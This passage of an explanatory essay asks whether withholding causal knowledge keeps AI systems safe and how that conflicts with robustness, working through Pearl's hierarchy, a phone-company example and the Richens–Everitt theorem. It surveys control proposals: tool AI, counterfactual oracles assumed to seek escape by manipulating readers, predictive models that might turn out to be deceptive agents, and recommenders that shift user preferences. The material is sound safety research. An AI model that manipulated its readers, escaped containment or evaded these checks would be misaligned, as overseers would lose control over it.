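# Keeping AI systems correlational for safety, and the demand for robustness

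## What it means to keep an AI system correlational

Keeping AI systems correlational is a proposed way of making them safe. A correlational system represents which things occur together, but not what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. It can forecast demand or flag a suspicious scan. The proposal holds that it would lack the knowledge needed to bring about a chosen outcome, so it could not set out to manipulate people, or to gather money, access or protection against shutdown as a means to some further goal.

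Patterns in the training data can stop holding when conditions change, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a law alters how people file claims. Buyers and regulators ask for systems that keep working through such changes, but those systems seem to need knowledge of causes. How seriously this demand conflicts with keeping systems correlational depends on what counts as causal knowledge and what it would take to withhold it.

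### Seeing, doing and imagining

Researchers usually describe causal knowledge using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which sorts questions about the world into three levels. In a note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, he calls the levels association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining.

The first level concerns how observing X should change one's belief in Y. For example, sales records are enough to establish that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. This is written P(Y | X), the probability of Y among the cases where X holds. The second level concerns what would happen to Y if someone set X from outside, such as how sales would change if the shop doubled its price. Old records cannot settle this on their own, because customers may respond to the new price in ways they had no reason to before. This is written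 P(Y | do(X = x)), where do(X = x) marks an intervention, meaning that someone sets X to x rather than just observing that value. The third level concerns what would have happened if something in a past case had been different, such as whether a headache would have passed without the aspirin.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the difference between seeing and doing. It treats the world as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its causes and from chance. To intervene on X is to replace the mechanism that normally sets X with a constant and leave all the other mechanisms unchanged. A causal model is then a graph of causes with probabilities attached, from which one can compute the distribution of outcomes under observation and under every intervention. The paper's table puts ordinary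 supervised learning, where a system learns to match examples to labels, at the first level (seeing). The table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) does the same, and puts multi-armed bandits (programs that try out options and record the reward from each) at the second (doing).

Seeing and doing can give results that differ in direction as well as size. Bareinboim and colleagues invent a drug that doctors prescribe mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everybody had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The third level adds what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment. The drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died and killed about 90% of the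 untreated patients who lived. No trial could measure those two shares directly, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

### The helpline example

A simpler invented case shows why the gap matters for planning and for coping with change. Each month, a phone company's customer has a line fault with probability 0.2. Customers with a fault call the helpline with probability 0.8 and leave the company with probability 0.5. For customers without a fault, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. Calling has no effect on whether a customer leaves.

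Suppose 200 of 1,000 customers have a fault. Of those 200, 160 call, as do 80 of the 800 without a fault. Of the 240 callers, 84 (35%) leave, 80 with a fault and 4 without. Of the 760 who don't call, 56 (7.4%) leave. The fault is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things (here, calling and leaving) go together although neither affects the other.

Now suppose the company forces every customer to ring the helpline, or closes it. Neither step repairs or creates any faults, so the same 140 customers in 1,000 leave either way.

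| Group or action | Share who leave |
|---|---|
| Customers who rang | 35% |
| Customers who did not ring | 7.4% |
| Everyone, if the company makes all of them ring | 14% |
| Everyone, if the company prevents all calls | 14% |
| Everyone, if the company removes all faults | 5% |

A manager who read the first two rows as effects would close the helpline and expect departures to fall from 14% to 7.4%, but the rate would not change. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) made this point about strategy using a letter from a company that insures college teachers. Its policyholders lived longer on average than people insured with ordinary commercial companies, but she observed that buying a policy would not lengthen a person's life.

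The last row of the table shows that a correlation can sometimes be useful for planning. Customers without a fault leave at 5%, and removing all faults would also bring the rate to 5%. The observed figure matches the effect because nothing else in the example drives both faults and departures. A system that held only the correlations could not tell that this comparison is a guide to action and the one about calls is not. It could still act on either, and Hobbhahn and Seiler make this general point in *Causality, transformative AI and alignment part I* with the example of a drug, which one can still take in the hope that the causal arrow runs the right way. A correlational system therefore plans badly, but this is a weaker safety property than being unable to act.

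The second failure can happen without a planner. Suppose the company moves fault reports to an app and asks a random 24% of customers to ring and confirm their address. Calls are now unrelated to faults. A fifth of callers have a fault and 14% leave, the same as for other customers. A predictor trained on last year's records still forecasts that 35% of callers and 7.4% of other customers will leave. This is a distribution shift, which means the system is used in different conditions from those it was trained in. Nearly every individual forecast is wrong, but the failure is easy to miss because the average forecast is still 14%, which is correct.

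Both failures occur because the company's new policy is an intervention on calls, meaning that it replaced the mechanism that used to determine them. Someone with a causal model who was told of the change would replace that one mechanism in the model and arrive at 14%. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a system whose performance stays close to optimal across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Their slides on the result give a medical example similar to the helpline. A diagnostic assistant learns from people who take painkillers when they feel ill, and is then used by someone who always takes them, on a doctor's orders, for recurring headaches. For that user, the painkillers no longer indicate a new illness.

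A predictor that used the fault records and ignored the calls would avoid this failure without representing any causes. It would give 50% and 5%, which would be right in both years. But it would work only as long as faults kept driving people away at the old rate. If a rival offered to buy out the contract of anyone with a bad line, this predictor would fail too. Robustness therefore has to mean performing close to the best possible across a *stated* set of shifts. How much causal knowledge it takes may depend a good deal on how large that set is.

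### What observation alone leaves open

No number of records would close the gap, because two companies can have identical records but different causes behind them. Suppose that at a second company, 24% of customers ring the helpline for reasons unrelated to their line, and the staff talk them through a reset that often breaks it. Two thirds of callers end up with a fault, compared with 5.3% of other customers, and faults drive people away as before. The joint frequencies of calls, faults and departures are all the same as at the first company. But at this company, forcing everyone to ring would raise the departure rate to 35%, and closing the helpline would cut it to 7.4%.

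Records of those three facts cannot distinguish the two companies, however many there are. Knowing when each fault and call happened would distinguish them, but only if we assume that later events do not cause earlier ones, and a hidden common cause could still mislead us. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, makes the same point about a lawn sprinkler and green grass. Their joint probability can be written as a product starting with either variable, and without the causal graph we cannot tell which factor an intervention on the sprinkler would replace.

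The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost any causal system, the facts at one of Pearl's levels do not determine all the facts at the level above. "Almost any" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, since every causal system has a counterpart that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More observational data and more computing power do not help, because the observations do not contain the missing information.

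If we assume a graph in which faults cause both calls and departures, the first company's records are enough to compute the effect of a call. The leaving rates with and without a fault, weighted by how common each case is, give 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. Bareinboim and colleagues develop general rules for inferences of this kind, and note that under fairly mild assumptions researchers can often recover fragments of the graph itself from observational data. The theorem therefore limits what follows from observation *alone*, and real learners usually have more than observations to work with.

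The statistician Andrew Gelman, in his review *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the do operator makes sense as a general construct. A commenter on the sprinkler article raised the milder objection that somebody has to choose how to divide the world into variables before any causal claim has a meaning. The reply conceded the point. It matters for the safety proposal because causal knowledge always concerns particular variables, so a system might have plenty of it about telephone lines and none about people.

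### Three restrictions with one name

"Keep the system correlational" can refer to a restriction on training data, on what the system represents or on how anyone uses its knowledge.

A developer who restricts the data trains the system only on passive observations. The system never acts and sees the result, and it gets no records of experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem seems to support this approach, but the assumptions just described are a way around it, and so is ordinary text, in which people report experiments and explain what causes what. Hobbhahn and Seiler want something close to the reverse of the proposal. They think transformative AI will plausibly need causal models, but they worry about systems that learn by intervening in the real world and would prefer a method that extracts causal models from observation. Economists already do this with natural experiments, in which an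 accident of policy or geography creates the variation an experimenter would otherwise introduce. On their view, observational training would be a safer way to gain causal knowledge rather than a barrier to it.

A restriction on representation is stricter. Whatever the data, the system must not contain a causal model of the matters in question, which is what the definition of a correlational system literally requires. This is hard to enforce because nobody can simply read off what a neural network represents or cleanly remove one piece of it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes capabilities as distributed across a network, so a change meant to remove one piece of knowledge could affect several capabilities. For example, deleting what a customer-service model has learned about how people react to pressure might well damage its ability to recognise an upset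 customer.

Under the restriction on use, a system may still represent causes, however accurately, but nothing may use them for planning, which means searching over possible interventions to find those whose predicted outcomes best serve a goal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) shows that this restriction is easy to break, because a predictive model becomes part of a planner as soon as someone always picks the action with the best predicted result, although planning is only one of its possible uses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the Scientist AI design, which takes this approach. The learned part stays a pure predictor, and any agency is in a scaffold, meaning explicit code around the model that people can audit.

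At the phone company, a system under this last restriction could correctly answer that closing the helpline would leave departures at 14%, but it would not look for such interventions on its own. Strictly speaking, this system is not correlational, and the demand for robustness does not obviously threaten it. The demand is a much greater problem for a system with no causal representation, because its designers have removed the knowledge it would need to handle the change in calls.

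### The argument in steps

The case for the restriction starts from the nature of the harms. Hammond and colleagues hold that manipulation, harm and intent, among other concepts, "cannot be grasped without a causal model of the world". Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, in the opening article of the same series, explain why goal-directed systems worry them more than other hazards. Many goals become easier to reach with more influence over the world, and a misaligned system might resist correction, which an asteroid does not. If steering the world takes causal knowledge, then withholding it looks like a way to remove the danger at its root. Set against the demand for robustness, the argument runs:

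1. Deliberate manipulation and instrumental planning (pursuing things such as access or resources because they help to reach another goal) need causal knowledge.
2. Withholding causal knowledge from a system therefore prevents them.
3. Users, including the buyers and regulators who decide what gets deployed, demand robust systems.
4. Robustness requires causal knowledge.

If all four hold, a system that satisfies its users has the knowledge it must lack to be safe in this way.

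Premise 1 is largely a matter of definitions and formal argument, with some support from observing systems that already influence people. It depends heavily on the word "deliberate". If a developer keeps whichever version of a recommender gets the most clicks, that version may steer its users quite effectively without representing any causes, because selection has taken the place of a causal model. Such cases are consistent with premise 1 but cast doubt on premise 2, since the system does harm without causal knowledge.

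Premise 2 also assumes that causal knowledge can be successfully withheld. Evidence on this comes from experiments that test what language models learn about causes from text, and from attempts to separate knowledge from planning. Withholding causal knowledge may also make a system less safe, because a system that cannot represent harm can hardly take care to avoid it. Richens and Everitt list an ability to understand harm and manipulation among the benefits of robust agents.

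The relevant evidence for premise 3 is laws, standards, procurement terms and what customers say they want. It has to show that someone demands good performance under the kinds of shift that require causal knowledge, not just that people like reliability in general. Hobbhahn and Seiler are right that correlations suffice for many purposes. For example, someone who hears an alarm can be careful without knowing what set it off, but the best response depends on whether it was a fire or an earthquake.

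Premise 4 has the most varied support, including the theorem of Richens and Everitt, which supports it directly within the theorem's assumptions. Controlled experiments can test whether predictors built on causes hold up better in new settings, and the record of deployed medical systems shows what happens to predictors when conditions change. However, Everitt and colleagues claim only that robust generalisation is "much easier" with a causal model. If nothing stronger is true, a robust correlational system would be harder to build but still possible, and the argument would not rule out the safety proposal. The argument also works only if premises 1 and 4 concern the same knowledge. A diagnostic system that copes with a new ward must have learned how treatments act on diseases, but that may not teach it anything about how to influence the doctors.

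## Proposals to limit what AI systems know about causes or do with that knowledge

Researchers have proposed several ways to get useful work out of a capable AI system without letting it steer events. Most restrict what the system, or the people running it, can do with its causal knowledge, rather than limiting the knowledge itself. One would instead keep systems ignorant of a single subject, human beings.

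### Advice without action

Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called tool AI in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*. He criticised the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for seeming to assume that any very capable AI would be an agent with its own goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to follow it or ask for another.

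Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action. A tool reports the calculation in a readable form, including the intermediate outcomes the action would probably cause and the other actions that score well. Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect the report to be deceptive. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and probably in far more capable systems.

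A tool AI therefore lacks only the power to execute. Its first step is already planning, which it needs causal knowledge to do well. With only correlations, it would repeat the phone company manager's mistake and recommend closing the helpline. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposted this part of the essay, used Pearl's do operator to ask whether the tool should predict what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the tool merely recommends it. The second prediction includes any effect the recommendation has on its readers.

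The protection comes from having a person decide whether to act on the system's recommendation. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* objected that advanced tools would be most valuable when their plans were too complicated for the user to understand, and in those cases reading the plan is a weak check. Another, a systems administrator, reported that once a program answered a question reliably, they routinely gave it the power to act with as little human input as possible. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that economic incentives will lead others to do the same.

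### Oracles and forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle is an AI system that answers questions and does nothing else. Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an oracle because writers on the subject usually pictured the oracle as an agent locked in a box. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately adopted that picture in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assumed that the oracle has unlimited intelligence, that its reward is highest if it escapes, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They reasoned that a design safe under these assumptions should also be safe in easier cases.

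A forecaster can do harm without any goal of escaping if its forecasts affect the thing it forecasts. Suppose a system predicts share prices and investors trade on its predictions. If it forecasts a fall, investors sell, the price falls, and the forecast proves accurate. If the reward depends only on accuracy, the system is rewarded as much for causing a fall as for predicting one that would have happened anyway.

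The *counterfactual oracle* of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes the reward for such forecasts. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle produces an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, a chance event hides the answer from everyone. They call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
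4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process waits for the true value of F, compares it with o and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The accuracy score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its actual expectation. An example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Let m be the average value of F when an erasure happens, v its variance and p the probability of an erasure. The oracle's expected reward is then −p × (v + (m − o)²). Nobody reads o after an erasure, so the choice of o cannot change m or v, and the oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering m, the expected value of F if nobody sees the forecast. The reward is always zero when someone reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

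Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did see it, each company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 unseen, for example, earned 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. The network learned only from rounds in which nobody saw its forecast. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the public ones, as intended. A public forecast of 10.5 for the same company would have come exactly true, so a system rewarded for accuracy in public rounds would have had an incentive to forecast 10.5 instead of 6.

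Users may even want a forecast to turn out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an oracle that identifies future risks, ideally so that people read the warning and prevent the event. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with an actual and a counterfactual world. The design removes the incentive to influence the actual world because nothing that happens there affects the reward.

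The design restricts what people can ask. A forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Users must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The network in the experiment needed no causal knowledge because the designers had in effect run the intervention for it. The erasures were random, so the average profit in the erased rounds was also the average profit under an intervention that hides the forecast. An oracle facing a new kind of question has no such rounds to learn from, so it would have to work out what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is a question about an intervention. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* explicitly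 depends on a causal model, since its erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This limits the oracle's output but not its knowledge or planning. It also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, and they warn against questions where the oracle would be "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

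### Predictors that model the whole world

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, applies a similar idea to large language models. They suggest that such a model may be best understood as predicting what a "camera" would record, where the camera is the whole process that collected the training text. To predict the text well, the model has to represent the world that produces it, including the writers and their surroundings. Users steer the model by conditioning, which means giving it observations and having it predict what is likely to accompany them. The main example is to supply the opening of a report on AI safety and let the model predict how capable human researchers would continue it. In 2023, they considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

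This proposal requires the model to have a great deal of causal knowledge. If a user conditions on a researcher starting a project and asks for the result a year later, the model has to estimate what the researcher does in between. The proposal limits the model's goal to making each prediction as accurate as possible, so the model would not, for instance, seize computers to improve its later predictions.

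Conditioning a model on an observation is a form of seeing rather than doing, so the model infers what probably led to the observation. In one example, a model learns that one of the paper's authors has left the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it may infer that he went home to his family. If it knows that he grew up there, it may instead infer that an earthquake drove him out. Similarly, an astonishingly good safety paper is evidence about who wrote it. If no human could plausibly have written it yet, the most likely author may be a powerful AI, and the model would then predict what that AI would write. An intervention would not support this inference, because it cuts the link between an event and its usual causes, but users of these models can supply only observations.

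Self-fulfilling forecasts are also a problem here. The model's own forecasts did not influence any event in the historical training data, so training neither rewards nor discourages considering how a forecast will affect events. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model that does consider this will favour forecasts that make the world more predictable, and they note that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

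They considered adapting the idea of the counterfactual oracle by conditioning on a random number that commits people to ignore the output. They were pessimistic about it, partly because the model might assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the random number generator than to a rare number having come up. Other AI systems might also predict the model's output and act on their predictions, so the output could have effects even if nobody read it. They concluded that users would probably have to condition on worlds that contain no powerful AI.

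Ideally, they want a predictor that never considers the effects of its own predictions, which is called consequence-blindness. This property is hard to define because a prediction can affect the world through its readers, through other AI systems or through the questions people ask next. The later Scientist AI design also relies on a predictor that has no preference about the effects of its answers.

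### Closing one causal route

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies a related idea to agents that act directly. The designer marks part of the environment as *delicate*, meaning that the state it should be in is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Training then rewards the agent only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

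To calculate this reward, the designer cuts the paths in a causal graph by which an action could change the delicate state. The designer then scores the agent's action as if that state had the values it would have had under some default action. For example, the designer could reward a recommender for the clicks it would get if users' tastes had developed as they do under random recommendations. Changing users' tastes would then bring the recommender no extra reward.

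Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that fetches an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. The agent still responds to where the person actually is. When the researchers made it act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way.

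A second experiment used a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific objective slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, though, as they did even when the recommendations were completely random. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability seems hard to prove, and that it was an unacknowledged assumption of several earlier methods.

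The method withholds only the reward for changing a user's beliefs, so the agent may still know exactly how to change them. The designer also needs a lot of causal knowledge. Experiments alone can measure the path-specific effect only over a single time step, so for longer periods the designer has to add assumptions or work in a simulation.

### Leaving out knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant, both affiliated with MIRI, come closer to proposing limits on what AI systems know. Their *Thoughts on Human Models*, summarised in MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019), called for more research on AI systems that work well without models of human beings.

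Their first argument is that modelling humans makes independent checks less reliable. Suppose an AI system designs the public transport for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is fairly strong evidence of a good design. If it does model human approval, the design may suit the inspectors better than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. Their second argument is that the first very capable system may have bugs that make it differ from what its developers intended, and its errors are likely to be less dangerous if it lacks knowledge of people. In their view, human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space".

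This restriction is looser than a ban on causal knowledge, because the transport system could know everything about how trains and tunnels work, but it is also tighter, because it covers correlational models of people. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. Including such models seems right if the concern is manipulation, since knowing which phrases go with approval may be enough to win over an inspector.

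Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to specify a task such as designing a transport system without describing the people it serves, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever made them. They also acknowledge a gap in their first argument. If developers reject designs that look flawed and keep adjusting the system until one passes, they are selecting for whatever gets past them, even if the system has no model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than that of a search inside the system. They also suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language models learn from human text, so their developers would have to filter the training data heavily or remove the knowledge of people later.

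### The case for withholding all causal knowledge

None of these authors defends the strict form of the restriction, under which a system would have no causal knowledge at all. Hobbhahn and Seiler don't defend it either in *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, since they expect transformative AI to have causal models. The strict form is still worth considering because, unlike the other proposals, it doesn't require trusting the system's motives.

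A tool AI is safe only if its report accurately summarizes its calculation. The counterfactual oracle is safe only if the reward governs its answers and nobody can tamper with the checking. Conditioning works only if training has produced a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues list a deceptive agent among the things a language model might be. In each case the system already has the dangerous knowledge, and a single mistake could make it available for use. A system that doesn't know how people respond to pressure cannot plan to put pressure on them, whatever its goals are. A thief also cannot get such plans from it by adding a program that picks the action with the best predicted result. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs applies here to every subject.

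However, a system without causal knowledge cannot predict the harm its own outputs do. Suppose such a system forecasts profits for the earlier company, which would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, by repeating the previous year's profit. Its first public forecast is 6 and the profit is 7.8. It then forecasts 7.8 and the profit is 8.88. Over the years both figures approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast, even though the system does not represent its own influence. Its error also shrinks every year, so anyone who checked only its accuracy would think it was improving. This may be harmless with profits, but if the system forecast withdrawals from a bank, the same loop could contribute to a run.

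A system that represented the effect of publishing its forecast could at least report the danger. Under the strict form, people have to supply that knowledge. Armstrong and O'Rourke could design the erasures because they knew that forecasts can move profits, and the designer of a path-specific objective has to know which causal paths to cut. This is feasible for share prices, where the feedback is familiar, but it would be much harder for a system that advises many people on many subjects, because its developers would have to anticipate every way an answer could change what it describes.

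## The theorem that robust decisions require a causal model

A system without causal knowledge is likely to fail when conditions change, but it is less obvious that it must fail. Richens and Everitt list reasons for doubt in the slides presenting their theorem. Causal models are hard to learn and seem unnecessarily powerful, and the best systems of the time had no explicit ones. Earlier theory on transferring knowledge between settings left the question open, because it covered only learners whose assumptions are all causal. Neural networks exploit many other regularities, which might have been enough to make them robust.

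The theorem rules this out for an idealised case. Roughly, if a system makes nearly the best possible decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment, then someone who sees only its decisions can work out the environment's causal model from them. This holds whatever the system's design or training. The theorem is the best support for the premise that robustness requires causal knowledge, but how well it supports that premise depends heavily on what "large enough" means.

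### Decisions, shifts and regret

Richens and Everitt represent a task as a *causal influence diagram*, a causal model with two extra nodes, one for the system's decision and one for its utility, the score it tries to maximise. The other variables make up the environment. A *policy* is a rule that gives a decision for each thing the system might observe, and its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy.

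In the phone company example, the environment consists of faults, calls and departures. Suppose the system bets on whether each customer will leave or stay, and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Arrows run from faults to calls and from faults to departures. Arrows also run from departures and bets to the score. If the system can see whether the customer called, another arrow runs from calls to bets.

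The distribution shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*, which apply a fixed function to the value of one variable, regardless of the values of the others. The simplest is do(X = x), which sets X to the constant x. Others add a fixed amount to a measurement or swap yes and no. A *mixture* picks one of several interventions at random. For instance, the company might make a customer ring with probability 0.6 and cancel the customer's contract with probability 0.4. Richens and Everitt leave out changes such as making calls depend on departures, because such a change is possible only if departures do not already depend on calls. Allowing it would assume part of the causal graph that the proof is supposed to derive.

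They also count *masking*, which hides some or all of the system's inputs, as a local intervention. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a detailed commentary on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. Hiding the calls from the system is different from fixing them at a constant value, which would also affect anything else that depends on them. The objection doesn't invalidate the proof, but it means the theorem also requires good decisions when inputs are missing.

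The theorem makes two assumptions about the task. The first is that the decision does not affect anything in the environment that the score depends on. A private bet on whether a customer will leave meets this condition, but a phone call persuading the customer to stay does not. The second is that the best policy depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. This fails if one decision is always best, or if the system can see everything that determines its score. For example, a system that could see whether the customer had already left could bet correctly without knowing why people leave.

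### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers a system with zero regret. For almost all diagrams that meet the two assumptions, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution over the *ancestors* of the utility, which are the variables that affect it directly or through other variables. In the betting task, departures and faults are always ancestors. Calls are ancestors only if the system sees them, because they then affect the bet.

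"Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem, so the exceptions require an exact coincidence. One exception is a variable that changes the spread of the score but not its average. A system that maximises its average score gains nothing by responding to that variable, so its decisions cannot reveal it.

Theorem 2 allows regret of up to δ under every shift. An observer can then recover an approximate causal model, and for small δ the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may omit some weak causal links, but every link it includes is real.

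In the other direction, Theorem 3 shows that a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to compute the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables, under any shift in how those variables arise. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. For example, the phone company could use its model of departures to plan staffing for the helpline. If repairs halved the fault rate to 0.1, the share of customers calling would fall from 24% to 17% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). The company could calculate this without collecting new records, which is also why such a model would be useful for planning.

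### Recovering a causal model from bets

The proof relies on the point at which the system's decision changes. Suppose all the inputs are hidden, and the system is told only which mixture of interventions the company is using. With probability p, the company makes the customer ring the helpline and leaves everything else alone. With probability 1 − p, it carries out do(leave), for instance by cancelling the contract.

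When p is close to 0, nearly every customer leaves, and the system should bet on "leaves". When p is 1, only 14% leave, and it should bet on "stays". In between, the probability of leaving is 0.14p + (1 − p). The better bet switches when this probability equals one half, at p = 0.5 / 0.86, or about 0.581.

An observer who doesn't know the 14% can work it out from the system's bets. They describe many mixtures to the system, with p drawn at random between 0 and 1, and record how it bets. The share of "leaves" bets gives an estimate of the switching point. If the system is optimal, the share of customers who would leave under do(call) must be 1 − 0.5/p, where p is the switching point, so a switching point of 0.581 gives 0.14. Repeating this with other interventions gives the results below. The second company is the one with identical records where calls cause faults rather than the reverse.

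| Intervention mixed with do(leave) | First company: switch | Share who leave | Second company: switch | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(call) | 0.581 | 14% | 0.769 | 35% |
| do(no call) | 0.581 | 14% | 0.540 | 7.4% |
| do(no fault) | 0.526 | 5% | 0.526 | 5% |
| do(fault) | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

The switch for do(fault) falls at exactly 1 only because the example's round numbers make the two bets equally good.

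The bets show that calls have no effect on departures at the first company and a large effect at the second. To find out whether that effect is direct, the observer sets both faults and calls. With the line kept free of faults, the switch is at 0.526 at both companies, whether or not the customer calls. Calls at the second company therefore make customers leave only by causing faults.

The observer then works backwards from departures to their causes. At the first company, 50% of customers with a fault leave and 5% of those without one do, so an overall departure rate of 14% means that a fifth of customers have a fault.

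Finding the link between faults and calls takes one more step, because calls affect the score only through the system's bet. The observer now lets the system see whether the customer rang, and describes two scenarios. In the first, which has probability p, the line has a fault, the company holds the customer to the contract so that they stay, and the customer rings or not as they normally would. In the second, which has probability 1 − p, the company makes the customer ring and then cancels the contract. Suppose the customer rang. At the first company, 80% of customers with a fault ring, so the two scenarios are equally likely when 0.8p = 1 − p, and the bet switches at p = 0.556. The observer divides 1 − p by p at that point and gets 0.8, the probability that a fault leads to a call. If the line in the first scenario has no fault, the bet switches at p = 0.909, and the same division gives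 0.1, the probability of a call without a fault.

These numbers make up the entire causal model of the first company, and the observer got them from a system that only ever bet on departures. Richens and Everitt discuss why this is surprising. A robust system's decisions encode how every variable upstream of the score responds to every other, even when the system cannot observe those variables. Their definition of robustness already concerns interventions, so one would expect the decisions to encode something about the effects of interventions, but they might have encoded only how the score responds.

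### When decisions are only nearly optimal

A system with some regret can switch slightly before or after the optimal point, because the two bets are almost equally good near it. If the phone company's system may have an expected score up to 0.05 below the best, it can switch anywhere between p = 0.552 and p = 0.610. The observer's estimate of departures under do(call) could then be anything from about 9% to 18%. With a regret of 0.1, the range is roughly 4% to 22%. The observer could still tell from either system that faults drive customers away, because that effect is so large, but couldn't detect an effect that raised departures from 14% to 16%.

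Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and one yes-or-no decision. They motivate this setup with the example of a doctor who decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. No one can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can cure them, and the way the doctor's decisions change after a treatment reveals how the diseases are related.

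In each environment, the researchers randomly chose the utilities, the probabilities and which hidden variable caused the other. They simulated an imperfect decision-maker that made the best decision unless the worse one was within the permitted regret, in which case it chose between the two at random. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The error appeared to grow more slowly than the regret.

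This experiment shows that an observer can extract causal structure from decisions that are far from perfect. It involved no training, so it provides no evidence on whether training produces systems robust enough for the theorem to apply.

*Proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a companion to the LessWrong summary, argues that Theorem 2 also relies on three unstated assumptions. The system's decisions must not be random, its regret must be within the bound for every observation it might make, and its switching points must be the optimal ones, slightly shifted. The first and third matter little for a bet with two options. A system that violates them might switch back and forth within the range where the bound permits either bet, but outside that range only one bet satisfies the bound, so the observer's estimate is still roughly right.

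The second assumption matters more in practice. Developers usually measure average performance, and a system can do well on average but badly in rare cases. If 2% of the phone company's customers run businesses, a system could lose every bet on them and still have an average regret of at most 0.02. Its decisions might then reveal nothing about why businesses leave.

### Why the theorem applies to predictors

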